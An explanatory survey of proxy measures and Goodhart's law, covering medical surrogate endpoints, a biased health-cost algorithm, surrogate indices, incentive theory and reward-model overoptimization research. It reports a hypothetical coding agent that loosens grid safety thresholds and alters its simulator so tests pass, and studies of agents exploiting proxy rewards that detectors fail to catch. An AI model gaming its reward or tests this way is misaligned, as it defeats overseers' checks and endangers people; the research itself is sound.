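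In Marklund and colleagues' energy-grid example, a coding agent earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Both changes raise the score and the risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer who thought of either change could forbid it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many other possibilities to list.

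The independence assumption is the easiest to dispute, because someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike a slightly different one, and a learned reward can use that similarity. A second theorem allows for this by sorting outcomes into groups that each have a single reward, independent of the other groups' rewards. The bound keeps the same form, but p becomes the attainability of a whole group. Since an agent may be able to reach some member of a group when it can't reach a particular one, the required information can fall sharply. Marklund and colleagues argue that it would stay very large for the coding agent, but they assume that all outcomes in a group are equally attainable in each environment.

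An early version of the paper defined catastrophe by what an agent would achieve by maximising an unrelated objective. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, by the same researchers, calls that approach problematic because its validity depends on facts about the environment that aren't obvious. Defining catastrophe by orthogonal value avoids this dependence, but the bound above uses the earlier definition.

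The argument assumes that the designer fixes the objective in advance, which may not be necessary. An agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and the designer could correct the objective after seeing what the agent does. The designer wouldn't have to describe a billion contingencies up front, but would have to make the corrections before the agent did any irreversible damage.

Another option is to limit optimisation pressure. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a proxy with very little information can help. They start from the policies that do best without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward, and penalise the agent for moving away from them. If there is a positive probability that some of these policies are better than others, then for any positive limit on the proxy's information, optimising some proxy within that limit at some strength does better than the starting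 policies. The theorem doesn't identify the proxy or the strength, so a designer has to look for them by experiment.

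## Testing a substitute measure against real outcomes

Designers who have records of past decisions and their results can test a proxy against them. Medicine has the most developed methods for this, because many of the outcomes that matter to patients take years to appear. A trial of a cancer drug may report tumour size because too few patients have died for the researchers to compare survival. Researchers call a measure a *surrogate* when they use it in place of a final outcome to judge an intervention's effect.

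Researchers can usually show easily that a surrogate is correlated with the outcome, for example that patients with bigger tumours die sooner, but it is much harder to show that a treatment that improves the surrogate will also improve the outcome.

### The drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

Some heart attack survivors have frequent extra heartbeats, which are a risk factor for sudden death. By the 1980s, drugs could suppress these beats, but nobody knew whether the drugs also reduced the risk of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this, and its *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide.

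The investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. In 1,727 of them, or 75 per cent, a drug suppressed the irregular beats, and only these patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. The drugs had therefore already improved the surrogate in everyone the investigators went on to compare. Over an average of ten months, the results were:

| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk |
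|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the relative risk of death ran from 1.6 to 4.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

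Although the extra beats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them, neither fact showed what would happen to patients who took the drugs.

### Prentice's criterion

In the same year, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition of a valid surrogate. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, explains that he wanted a test for an effect on the surrogate to be a valid test for an effect on the outcome too. His main criterion is that, among people with the same surrogate value, the outcome doesn't depend on who had the treatment. Let S be the surrogate, Y the outcome and W the treatment (1 for treated patients and 0 for the others). Then

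P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

Suppose that a drug lowers blood pressure and researchers want to use blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes. The criterion might hold or fail like this:

| | Untreated | Treated, criterion holds | Treated, criterion fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with high blood pressure | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Stroke risk at high blood pressure | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Stroke risk at normal blood pressure | 2% | 2% | 7% |
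| Overall stroke risk | 8% | 4% | 9% |

The drug has the same effect on blood pressure in both treated columns. In the last column it also adds five percentage points to the risk at every level of blood pressure, and this outweighs the benefit.

When the criterion holds in a randomised trial, the distribution of outcomes in each group is

P(Y | W) = Σ P(Y | S = s) P(S = s | W),

where the sum covers all values s of the surrogate. The treatment appears only in the last factor, so it can change the outcome only by changing the surrogate. A treatment that leaves the surrogate's distribution alone can't affect the outcome.

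A treatment can change a surrogate without changing the outcome it stands for. If very low blood pressure is as dangerous as very high blood pressure, a drug that moves patients from one extreme to the other has a large effect on the surrogate but none on the number of strokes. Prentice therefore also required that any effect on the surrogate change the average risk of the outcome.

*Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists the checks that researchers run in practice:

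1. The treatment affects the outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The outcome depends on the surrogate.
4. Given the surrogate, the outcome doesn't depend on the treatment.

Researchers need a trial that recorded the treatment, the surrogate and the final outcome for every patient. The treatment must also have helped or harmed patients, since check 1 fails if the outcome is the same in both groups.

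Check 4 is the hardest to establish. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, counts it as met if the treatment effect is no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the surrogate. But an effect can also be insignificant because the trial is small. In the blood pressure example, a trial with 100 patients in each group would estimate the five-point harm with a standard error of about 3.6 points, so it would usually miss the harm and the surrogate would pass. With 1,000 patients in each group, the standard error would be about 1.1 points and the trial would almost always detect the harm. Researchers should therefore report a confidence interval for the remaining effect, to show how much harm the data can't rule out.

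Few surrogates are likely to meet the criterion exactly, because most treatments affect the body in more than one way. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the criterion a very high and probably unrealistic standard. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a 2024 guideline, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

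### The same condition as a sufficient statistic

Prentice's criterion has the same form as the definition of a sufficient statistic. A summary T is sufficient for an unknown quantity θ if

P(data | T, θ) = P(data | T).

The definition becomes Prentice's criterion when the data are a patient's surrogate value and outcome, the summary is the surrogate value, and the unknown quantity is whether the patient had the treatment. If a surrogate meets this criterion, then once its value is known, the outcome adds no information about whether the patient was treated. In the same way, once the number of heads is known, the order of the tosses adds no information about a coin's bias.

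In the blood pressure example, if half the patients took the drug, a patient with normal blood pressure has a 75 per cent chance of having taken it. When the criterion holds, learning that the patient had a stroke leaves this chance at 75 per cent. When the criterion fails, learning about the stroke raises it to 91 per cent, because the drug causes strokes that blood pressure doesn't explain.

A statistician who assumes that coin tosses are independent can prove that the number of heads is a sufficient statistic. No such proof exists for blood pressure as a substitute for counting strokes, because the relation between the two depends on how a drug acts on the body, and a new drug may act differently.

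### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate that goes with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. The simplest case involves direct harm. Suppose a treatment raises the surrogate by 1, each unit of the surrogate adds 2 to the outcome, and the treatment also does direct harm of 3. The effect on the outcome is then

2 × 1 − 3 = −1.

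If a trial measured only the surrogate, we would predict a gain of 2. CAST fits this pattern, although its investigators could not establish how the drugs raised mortality.

The paradox can also arise without direct harm if something unmeasured affects both the surrogate and the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that, for this reason, a change to an online service might increase short-term engagement but reduce long-term retention.

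To see how, let U be how keen a subscriber is, S the hours they spend on a website, and Y a score for how likely they are to renew. Keen subscribers spend more time on the site and renew more often, but time on the site is itself slightly annoying, so

Y = 3U − S.

At first, hours (S) depend only on keenness (U), with S = U. In the company's records, each extra hour therefore goes with two more points on the renewal score (Y = 2S). The company then hides the search box, which adds an hour to everyone's visits without making anyone keener, and the renewal score falls by one point.

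This example has the same numbers as the direct-harm example, and a trial couldn't tell them apart. If W is 1 for subscribers without a search box, then S = U + W. Substituting U = S − W into the equation for renewals gives

Y = 3(S − W) − S = 2S − 3W,

which is also the equation for a treatment with a direct harm of 3. Prentice's criterion fails in both cases, so a large enough trial would reject the surrogate, but the failure wouldn't reveal the cause. The cause matters to anyone who wants to repair the measure. With direct harm, they could measure the side effect as well. With the hidden search box, they should stop treating extra hours as a good thing.

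Even proof that the surrogate causes better outcomes isn't enough. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that knowing the sign of the surrogate's average causal effect on the outcome can't rule the paradox out. Consider an app that is meant to help pupils by making them study more:

| Pupils | Change in study time | Marks gained per extra hour | Change in marks |
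|---|---|---|---|
| Confident half | +2 hours | 1 | +2 |
| Struggling half | −1 hour | 5 | −5 |
| Average | +0.5 hours | 3 | −1.5 |

Suppose studying raises every pupil's marks, and an app increases average study time and affects marks only through study time. Average marks can still fall if the app reduces study time for the pupils who gain most from studying.

Statisticians have worked out conditions that exclude the paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives a set of three from earlier work by Parast and colleagues:

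- In each group, people with higher surrogate values tend to have better outcomes.
- For every possible level of the surrogate, the treated group has at least as large a share of people above that level as the untreated group.
- Among people with the same surrogate value, treated people do at least as well as untreated people.

If all these conditions hold, a positive effect on the surrogate implies a positive effect on the outcome. They are weaker than Prentice's criterion in one respect, since they allow beneficial direct effects. If all the pupils started with the same study time, the app fails the condition about shares because it reduces study time for half of them. The direct-harm treatment and the hidden search box fail the condition about people with equal surrogate values.

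In a new trial that measures only the surrogate, researchers can check the condition about shares but not the one about people with equal surrogate values, which requires outcomes from both groups. They use a surrogate to avoid waiting for those outcomes, so they have to justify the second condition from earlier trials or from knowledge of how the treatment works.

### How much of the effect the surrogate explains

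Since few surrogates meet Prentice's criterion exactly, researchers have looked for ways to measure how nearly they meet it. One is the *proportion of treatment effect explained*, which Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed in 1992. It compares the treatment's total effect on the outcome with the effect that remains after adjustment for the surrogate:

proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect / total effect).

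The proportion is 100 per cent if no treatment effect remains after adjustment, and 0 if adjustment makes no difference. The calculation uses the same data as Prentice's checks, which can come from a single trial.

Despite its name, this quantity isn't really a proportion, because it can be negative or exceed 100 per cent. The table gives four treatments that each improve the outcome by 2 through the surrogate:

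| Effect through the surrogate | Direct effect | Total effect | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 133% |
| 2 | −3 | −1 | −200% |

A score of 100 per cent doesn't prove that a drug affects the outcome only through the surrogate. A drug that also has a direct benefit of 3 and a direct harm of 3 can get this score because the two cancel. If chemists then remove the direct benefit, the surrogate still improves by the same amount, but the outcome is worse than with the original drug.

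The proportion explained is also imprecise unless the treatment has a large effect, because the total effect is in the denominator. If the adjusted effect is 1 and the confidence interval for the total effect runs from 0.5 to 3.5, the proportion explained could be anything from −100 to 71 per cent.

Unmeasured causes also distort the proportion explained. Hiding the search box affects renewals only through the extra hours, so the proportion should be 100 per cent. It comes out at −200 per cent, because the total effect is −1 and the effect after adjusting for hours is −3. Random assignment doesn't prevent this error, because it makes the two groups comparable as a whole but not among subscribers with equal hours. At any given number of hours, subscribers without a search box are less keen on average, since hiding it added to their hours.

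### Comparing effects across many trials

If researchers have many trials, they can test a surrogate without adjusting for it. For each trial, they calculate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. They then check how well the surrogate effects predict the outcome effects, a relationship called *trial-level association*. They often report it as R², the share of the variation in outcome effects that surrogate effects account for. *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* describes this approach and Prentice's criteria as the two classical ways to test whether a marker can stand in for protection against disease.

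Comparing treatments' effects on the substitute measure with their effects on the real outcome is closer to what designers need than a correlation among patients, because it relates changes that the treatments caused. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), patients with more extra heartbeats were more likely to die, but drugs that reduced the extra beats increased deaths.

Trial-level association can be useful even when Prentice's criterion fails. Suppose every drug in a class does direct harm of 3 and each unit of the surrogate adds 2 to the outcome:

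| Trial | Effect on surrogate | Effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 |

The surrogate predicts the outcome perfectly (R² is 1), but a drug in this class has to raise the surrogate by more than 1.5 to do any good. Someone who saw only the high R² might approve the drug in trial A. Researchers should therefore report both the strength of the association and the smallest surrogate effect that predicts a benefit.

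A high R² can arise by chance when there are few trials. If the true effects on the substitute and on the real outcome are unrelated and normally distributed, R² will exceed 0.8 about 30 per cent of the time with three trials and about once in 2,000 times with ten. Each trial also measures both effects in the same patients, so if chance puts healthier people in the treated group, both effects will look better than they are. This can create an association that has nothing to do with the treatments.

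The method's main practical difficulty is that it needs a lot of data. Each trial has to run until researchers know the final outcomes, and a new class of drug has no such trials yet.

### Drugs approved on surrogates

Regulators often have to rely on a surrogate before anyone has validated it. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs that improve a surrogate "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". Manufacturers must then run confirmatory trials.

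*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, published in 2025, examined 102 confirmatory trials of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022:

| Result | Trials |
|---|---|
| Significant effect on overall survival | 34 of 102 (33%) |
| Significant effect on quality of life | 14 of the 35 that reported it (40%) |
| High clinical benefit on a European rating scale | 46 of the 98 that could be rated (47%) |

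These figures don't mean that two-thirds of the drugs failed to extend life. A trial may be too small or too short to detect an effect on survival, and patients in the comparison group may switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse. The main analysis covers drugs that went on to full approval, but the percentages were similar when the researchers added drugs whose approval was withdrawn.

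Counting only finished trials leaves out many drugs for which patients and doctors still have only surrogate evidence. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* reports that nearly half of the uses that got accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* cites an earlier study of cancer drug approvals from 2008 to 2012, in which 67 per cent relied on a surrogate. After a median of several years on the market, 86 per cent of these either had shown no gain in survival or had an unknown effect on it.

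### An accurate prediction of the wrong quantity

A proxy can also mislead people who aren't trying to change it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a program that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. The target was health need, but the program predicted each patient's medical costs over the next year. This seemed reasonable because sicker people tend to have higher costs.

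The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The program predicted costs well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of risk scores, later care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Anyone who compared the program's predictions with actual costs would have found little wrong.

But Black patients were less healthy than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the extra-care programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients with the same score also had worse blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more anaemia.

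The reason was that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible causes, including difficulty reaching a clinic, discrimination, and lower trust in doctors. The program didn't use race as an input, but an accurate prediction of costs still reproduced the difference in spending.

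This check resembles Prentice's, with race in place of the treatment. If the score had captured need, Black and White patients with equal scores would have been equally ill on average. The researchers simulated a correction by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. This raised the proportion of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

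They also trained new programs on the same inputs, to predict either total costs or active chronic conditions. Here are the results for the patients each program ranked in its top 3 per cent:

| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs | Share of patients who were Black |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

Changing the quantity the model predicted made the program somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. Improving the cost predictions would not have had this effect. A designer who reports a model's accuracy should therefore also compare its scores with a direct measure of the target, separately for each group whose results might differ.

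Diagnosed chronic conditions are a proxy too, because they leave out illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. A program that predicts diagnoses could therefore still underestimate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor.

### Combining several short-term measures

One surrogate rarely captures every way an intervention affects an outcome, but several together may come closer. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine short-term measures into a single prediction of the long-term outcome. They use an experiment that records the treatment and the short-term measures, and separate historical records of the short-term measures and the long-term outcome.

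1. From the historical records, estimate the average long-term outcome for each combination of short-term measures and background characteristics. This estimate is the *surrogate index*.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Compare the average index of the treated and untreated groups.

With a linear model, researchers multiply the treatment's effect on each measure by that measure's coefficient in the historical data and add the results. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 1. If each maths point predicts a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the graduation rate and each reading point predicts a rise of 1, the estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 1, or 3 percentage points.

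Three assumptions make this estimate equal to the true long-term effect, on average:

- *Unconfoundedness*: within the experiment, treatment is unrelated to people's potential outcomes once researchers account for background characteristics. Random assignment ensures this.
- *Surrogacy*: Prentice's criterion holds for the short-term measures taken together, given the background characteristics.
- *Comparability*: people with the same short-term measures and characteristics have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in the experiment and in the historical records. Every combination that occurs in the experiment must also be possible in the records.

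Smaller classes would violate surrogacy if they also improved social skills that affect earnings but don't show up in test scores. Comparability would fail if employers had begun to value reading skills more since the pupils in the historical data left school.

Athey and colleagues prove that researchers can't test these assumptions with the two sets of data alone. Neither set records both the treatment and the long-term outcome for the same person, so no pattern in the data could contradict surrogacy. Researchers have to find evidence elsewhere, such as in an older experiment whose long-term results they already know.

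The researchers did this with a job training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and tried to estimate them using historical data from three others. Employment, earnings and welfare records from the first six quarters produced estimates close to the true effect over nine years. For employment, the standard error was 35 per cent smaller than when they used the long-term outcomes directly.

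The estimate is more precise because the index leaves out variation in long-term employment that the short-term measures don't predict. If surrogacy holds, that variation is just noise, but otherwise it includes some of the treatment's effect, and the researchers get a wrong estimate with a narrow confidence interval.

### Choosing metrics for online experiments

Technology companies have a similar problem, because they want to know effects over months or years but most of their experiments last two weeks or less. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks as a surrogate for purchases. In the historical data, the adverts were informative and people who clicked often bought the product. But a clickbait advert gets more clicks without making anyone more interested in buying.

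Adding the time that people spend on the website makes the surrogate more reliable. Suppose that in the historical data half of those who click stay for at least a minute, that 40 per cent of these people buy the product, and that nobody else does. For every 100 people who see each advert:

| | Old advert | Clickbait advert |
|---|---|---|
| People who click | 2 | 6 |
| People who stay for a minute | 1 | 1 |
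| Purchases predicted from clicks alone | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Purchases predicted from clicks and time | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If an advertiser predicts from clicks alone, clickbait looks three times as good as the old advert. If the advertiser uses both measures, they can see that the clickbait has achieved nothing.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) applied the surrogate index to price discounts meant to keep customers and increase revenue. Surrogacy requires that discounts affect these long-term results only through what the company observed early on, such as how much customers read or watched and how much they spent. A discount that taught customers to wait for the next sale could violate this requirement, because its effect on revenue might appear only after the measurements ended.

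Adding more measures doesn't necessarily correct for unmeasured causes. If keen customers both use a product more and stay longer, ten measures of use may all reflect keenness. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a method for cases where such unobserved confounding violates the usual assumptions.

Companies that have run many experiments can also use the average results of each one to learn how short-term measures relate to the long-term outcome. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) shows that this relaxes the surrogacy and comparability assumptions, because the relationship has to hold only for averages, not for the whole distribution of individual outcomes. The company needs at least as many completed experiments as it has short-term measures, and usually far more.

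### When another measure adds information

Every extra measure takes effort to collect, so designers also need to know when one is worth adding. The economist Bengt Holmström studied a version of this question in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). An employer wants a worker to make an effort but can't observe it, so pay has to depend on some result x. Holmström worked out when a further measure y would allow a better contract.

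His answer, the *informativeness principle*, is that y is valuable if and only if it reveals something about the worker's effort e that x doesn't. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), he writes the case in which y is worthless as

f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) h(y | x),

where f, g and h are probability densities. Effort doesn't appear in h, so once the employer knows x, y has no further connection with effort. This is Prentice's criterion again, with effort in place of the treatment, x in place of the surrogate and y in place of the outcome. Prentice wanted the surrogate to make the outcome uninformative about the treatment, so that researchers could do without it. Holmström's employer should likewise do without y when x makes it uninformative about effort.

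Holmström uses accident insurance as an example. Suppose careful drivers have a 10 per cent chance of an accident each year and careless drivers have a 20 per cent chance. If half of all accidents are severe for both kinds of driver, careless drivers are twice as likely to have a severe accident and twice as likely to have a minor one. Once the insurer knows that an accident happened, it learns nothing more about the driver's care from the size of the damage, so it should charge the same deductible for every accident and pay the rest.

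Now suppose that 80 per cent of careless drivers' accidents are severe. A careless driver is 3.2 times as likely as a careful one to have a severe accident (16 per cent against 5 per cent), but slightly less likely to have a minor one (4 per cent against 5 per cent). The size of the damage is therefore evidence of whether the driver was careless, and a better contract would take it into account.

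In Holmström's model, a noisy measure can still be useful, because the employer can give it less weight. So can a measure that doesn't capture effort directly. For example, the sales of other shops can help an employer judge a shop manager, because they show whether the market was good or bad.

Holmström's proof of the informativeness principle replaces the worker's full choice of effort with a condition on small changes in effort, which isn't always valid. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* shows that the principle can fail when this replacement is invalid, but that a signal almost always has value if it meets a stronger, "global" version of informativeness.

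The basic model has only one kind of effort, which is a more serious limit for designers. Real workers divide their time between tasks, and rewarding an informative measure can make them divide it badly. Holmström warns that ranking colleagues against each other may reveal more about their effort but can also discourage them from helping one another. He also mentions the American bank Wells Fargo, where strong incentives led some managers to sell phony accounts. The number of accounts may well have been informative about how hard honest staff were working, but rewarding it also gave staff a reason to create phony ones.

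### Interventions unlike those already tried

All these tests use past interventions, so they validate a surrogate only for interventions that work in a similar way. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* notes that a marker may meet Prentice's criteria for one intervention and fail them for others. In the blood pressure example, the drug that meets the criterion and the drug that causes strokes have the same effect on blood pressure, so even if blood pressure predicted outcomes perfectly for the first drug, it would not reveal the second drug's side effects.

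Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. If six quarters of employment records predict the long-term effects of many job training programmes, they will probably predict those of the next one. They would be much less reliable for a programme that paid employers to keep people on for exactly six quarters.

Researchers can also test whether a surrogate remains reliable under specified changes. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) assesses whether a surrogate stays positively aligned with treatment effects on individuals across a class of possible conditions, not just those in the original data. Researchers still have to choose that class, and the relationship can fail for an intervention outside it. For example, an advertiser who has validated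 clicks and reading time on 500 informative adverts has little evidence that these measures work for an advert that disables the back button.

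## Testing a measure by optimising against it

Records of past decisions cover only options that somebody has tried, but an optimiser can find new ones, such as the advert that disables the back button. Designers can look for these in advance by optimising the measure themselves, in a simulation or another setting where failures do no harm, and recording what happens to the target.

A correlation check can't replace this test. Pan and colleagues ran trained agents 30 times each and compared the proxy and true rewards across the runs. In most cases the correlation was clearly positive, even where training had lowered the true reward. This correlation covers only runs of the same agent, and a lucky run tends to do well on both rewards. Because it leaves out less optimised agents, it can miss the damage that optimisation does.

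### Four mechanisms and their signs

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which optimisation breaks the relation between a measure and its target.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure is the target plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where the target X and the noise Z are independent and normally distributed. An option whose score is s points above average has a target value that is, on average, above average by

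s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the noise has a third of the target's variance, an option that scores 4 points above average is about 3 points above average on the target. The sign of this mechanism is a target that keeps rising but falls short of the score by a steady proportion.

In *extremal* Goodhart, the relation between the score and the target holds over the ordinary range but fails outside it. The designer may have fitted too simple a rule, such as a straight line through part of a curve. Or the world may work differently at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low at speeds above those it was designed for. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. The sign of extremal Goodhart is that the target rises with the score at first, then levels off or falls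 as the options become unlike those the designer studied.

In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't change the target. Pupils with high grades usually know more, so a college that selects them gets knowledgeable students, but a teacher who alters pupils' grades doesn't change what they know. You can recognise this problem when the measure predicts the target while people only observe or select, but stops predicting it when they raise the measure directly.

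In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. The sign of this problem is that the measure becomes less closely related to the intended goal after people learn how it will affect them, and the errors benefit whoever produces the scores. The problem may not show up across the full set of options. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an agent whose chosen metric is uncorrelated with its goal overall but correlated with it among the options the regulator selects.

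The mechanisms often occur together, and a graph of score against target can't always distinguish them. Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments. To tell these two apart, a designer has to change the suspected feature alone, for example by making an answer longer without adding information.

### The gold-score experiment

The standard experiment has four steps:

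1. Choose a trusted "gold" score to stand for the target.
2. Build a proxy from a limited number of the gold score's judgements.
3. Starting from an ordinary policy, optimise the proxy by increasing amounts.
4. At each amount, record both scores and plot them against the distance from the starting policy.

Human judgement would be the natural gold score for a language model, but collecting enough of it to plot the curves is expensive. Researchers therefore usually use a large reward model in place of people and train smaller reward models to imitate it.

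*Best-of-n sampling* is the simplest way to optimise against a proxy. The model writes n answers to a question, the proxy scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Increasing n optimises more strongly against the proxy without changing the model.

Researchers usually measure the distance between the old and new policies as *KL divergence*, in units called nats. For each answer, they take the natural logarithm of how many times likelier it is under the new policy than under the old one, then average this over the answers the new policy gives. If the new policy returns only the better half of the old policy's answers, each of those answers becomes twice as likely, so the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

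For best-of-n, the distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, which takes only a few steps to derive:

1. Let u be an answer's rank under the proxy, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Under the starting policy, every rank is equally likely.
2. The best of n answers has rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n answers could be the winner and the other n − 1 must rank below it.
3. The distance is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹), which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u.
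4. For the winning answer, log u averages −1/n, which gives the formula.

For n = 16, this is log 16 − 15/16 = 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. Other values show how slowly the distance grows:

| Answers sampled (n) | Distance in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 |

If answers can tie, the formula gives an upper limit on the distance.

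### The curves of 2022 and what came after

Gao and colleagues ran the experiment with models from the GPT-3 family. Their gold score came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of the comparisons to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

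The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early benefit of optimising and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.3 for best-of-n. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), or 1.67, which means choosing from about 43 answers. It returns to zero at twice that d, which would take about 180,000 answers.

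Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

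Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did to have the same effect, good or bad, so a distance of 6 nats doesn't represent the same optimisation pressure under both methods. Some changes to a policy add distance without affecting either score, while a small, well-chosen change can alter behaviour a lot. In a post about its work on models such as GPT-3, OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning could typically go about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers to go that far.

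Later researchers found similar curves with *direct alignment* methods, which train a language model on preference data without building a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

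In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how much further a designer can usefully optimise against a proxy when it is trained on more data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

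Their theory explains why the growth is so slow. It treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. After M comparisons, a policy at distance K from the start can gain at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data limit from 3.77σ to 5.16σ. That is 500 times as much data for a 37 per cent higher ceiling. Going further than about log(pM) nats can't raise the ceiling, and it risks overoptimisation.

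The fitted curve accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold scores, and the pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, however, they couldn't distinguish the curve from growth with the plain logarithm. They simulated policy training by reweighting sampled answers, and have yet to test the law with real policy training or human preferences. They needed the gold score to find each peak, so a designer who has only the proxy can't find it the same way.

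### Sudden drops and the critical point

Pan and colleagues found in 2022 that a designer can't always see a decline coming in time to stop. Five of their nine proxies lowered the true reward, and four of those did so through a *phase transition*. Above some model size, the agent switched to a qualitatively different behaviour, such as keeping cars on the ramp, and the true reward fell sharply. Only the insulin proxy caused a decline without such a transition.

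Besides using larger models, the researchers increased optimisation pressure by giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration. Its proxy reward stayed about the same but its true reward fell, so a designer who watched only the proxy would have missed the drop.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They judged each detector by how often it gave a bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one, which would happen half the time by chance. Every detector they tested fell below 60 per cent on at least one task.

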